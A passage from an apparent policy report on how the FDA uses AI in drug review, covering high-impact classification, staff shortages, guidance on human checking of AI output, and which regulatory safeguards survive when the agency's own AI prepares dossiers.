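Federal policy classes AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must take extra steps with such AI, including testing it before use, assessing its impact, monitoring its performance and training its users. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that HHS had classed only two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, neither of them at the FDA. The Department of Veterans Affairs had classed 59% of its uses as high-impact.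 HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions.

This definition allows circular reasoning. An agency can argue that an AI's output isn't a principal basis for a decision because a human expert makes the decision. Whether that is true depends on how substantive the expert's review is, much as the EU's Court of Justice reasoned in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case. So an agency that assumes its reviewers are effective can avoid the monitoring that might have shown they aren't.

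The FDA also has fewer people to do the checking. In the 2025 fiscal year, the drug center lost a net 1,093 employees and the biologics center 224 (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA’s drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*). Steven Grossman, a consultant who follows the agency, calculated that the remaining 6,100 employees would have to be 20% more productive to do the work of the previous 7,400. The agency was still recovering in November 2026, with more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). PharmaVoice reports that many experienced managers had taken early retirement. They may have been the people best able to recognise a mistake that looks plausible.

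A staff shortage makes AI more useful and careful checking less likely. If the toxicologist has to review six dossiers in the time she used to have for five, she has a sixth less time for each. Her four hours of checking fall to three hours and 20 minutes, so she can check 100 data points instead of 120.

It is also unclear who now sets the rules. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had all left by July 2026. The acting commissioner said AI remained a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and drug regulation, said it was unclear who led and governed agency-wide efforts, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*

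Following an executive order, the FDA has used "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" since 16 November 2026. Both terms mean the same technology and will appear during the transition, so a search for the rules using only one will miss some documents.

### What guidance asks of human checkers

Evidence bodies have written their own rules for AI. The RAISE guidance (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) advises people who build, choose and use AI tools for reviews. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence supported it in a joint 2025 position statement. Under the statement, authors remain responsible for their review, including the decision to use AI. They should be able to show that AI has not weakened the review's methods, and should report any AI that makes or suggests judgements, such as which studies to include.

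NICE, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for, published a position statement on AI in 2024 for companies and others that send it evidence. NICE wants AI to add to human involvement rather than replace it, and asks submitters to declare and justify their use of AI.

The FDA and the EMA jointly issued ten broad, non-binding principles for AI in drug development in January 2026. One calls for testing the complete system, including how people interact with the AI, to a degree that fits the risk. Of all these documents, this one comes closest to addressing whether the human check works. An organisation could meet this principle by planting errors in a dossier and counting how many the reviewers find.

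None of the documents appears to require measuring how often the human reviewer catches the tool's mistakes, let alone a minimum rate. They call for evidence that the tool works and for a person who takes responsibility, but largely leave it to organisations to find out whether that person notices the mistakes.

There are two good reasons not to set a single minimum catch rate. Catch rates depend heavily on the type of error, so an organisation could pass by planting mistyped numbers and avoiding misread methods. Small organisations would also struggle to run enough tests. Requiring organisations to measure and publish their catch rates, along with the kinds of error planted, would avoid the first problem and ease the second if several organisations pooled their tests. It would also help readers judge how far to trust a claim such as "human experts verified the output".

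### Which older safeguards carry over

The safeguards described above protect a regulator from an applicant. When the regulator's own AI prepares the dossier, some still work almost unchanged, but others lose the independence that made them useful.

| Safeguard | When the AI works for the reviewer |
|---|---|
| Register of all trials | Still works if someone compiles the list without the AI |
| Analysis plan fixed in advance | Still works if the agency also fixes the criteria, prompts and model version |
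| Re-analysis of raw data | Works if the statistician doesn't start from the AI's table |
| Site inspections | The equivalent is comparing a random sample of the AI's entries with their sources |
| Separate disciplinary reviews | Weaker if every discipline consults the same AI |
| Advisory committee | Weaker if the AI also prepared its briefing papers |

The toxicologist would benefit most from the register, because she could use it to find out that 40 studies exist. It works best for a new drug, whose maker had to register its trials with the regulator. For an old drug or a food chemical, much of the evidence comes from academic studies that nobody had to register, so she would need a second search.

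Fixed plans matter because, as Turow notes, an AI's output can vary from one query to the next. Suppose Elsa concluded "no sign of liver harm" on one run in five. A reviewer who hoped for that answer and asked five times would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) of getting it at least once. She could then put that run in the file, much as the antidepressant articles presented whichever outcome looked best. She could do this without being dishonest, because it's natural to rephrase a question when an answer looks wrong. The agency can prevent this by deciding in advance how many runs count and logging all of them. A log would also help if someone challenged the decision in court. Jason Conaty, a lawyer, told BioSpace that it might otherwise be impossible to reconstruct how the agency reached a decision that involved AI.

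Separate reviews are the safeguard that AI summaries weaken most. If a physician, a statistician and a toxicologist all read the same AI summary and it omits a problem, they could easily all miss it. Athni similarly worries that an error in retrieving or combining data in HALO could spread through the whole review. The FDA's list of tasks for AI agents includes both pre-market review and "review validation". Using the same system for both would make the validation less independent, as if the applicant's statistician carried out the FDA's re-analysis.

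HALO could also weaken the safeguard that keeps companies' files separate. The FDA is not allowed to use one company's application to inform its review of another's. Turow notes that the clumsiness of the old systems helped keep these files apart, and that staff might now combine them by accident. But the restriction could also hinder the review of the liver dossier, because the best evidence of harm might be in a competitor's file on a similar drug. An AI could find that evidence, but the toxicologist could not lawfully rely on it.

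An FDA reviewer knows that the company wants approval, so she reads its summary with suspicion. She may be less suspicious of a summary from a colleague or from the agency's own software. The company also faces legal penalties if it submits false data, whereas nobody can be punished in the same way for an unintentional software error.

The applicant may end up checking the regulator's AI, but only for errors that hurt its product. Turow advises companies to look for unsupported AI-generated reasoning in what the FDA sends them, and they have a strong incentive to challenge it when it counts against them. Suppose the AI makes 20 errors in assessing a drug, ten in the drug's favour and ten against it. If the company successfully challenges eight of those against it and keeps quiet about the rest, 12 errors remain, and ten of them favour the drug. The regulator can offset this by spending more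 of its own checking time on the entries that make a drug look safe.
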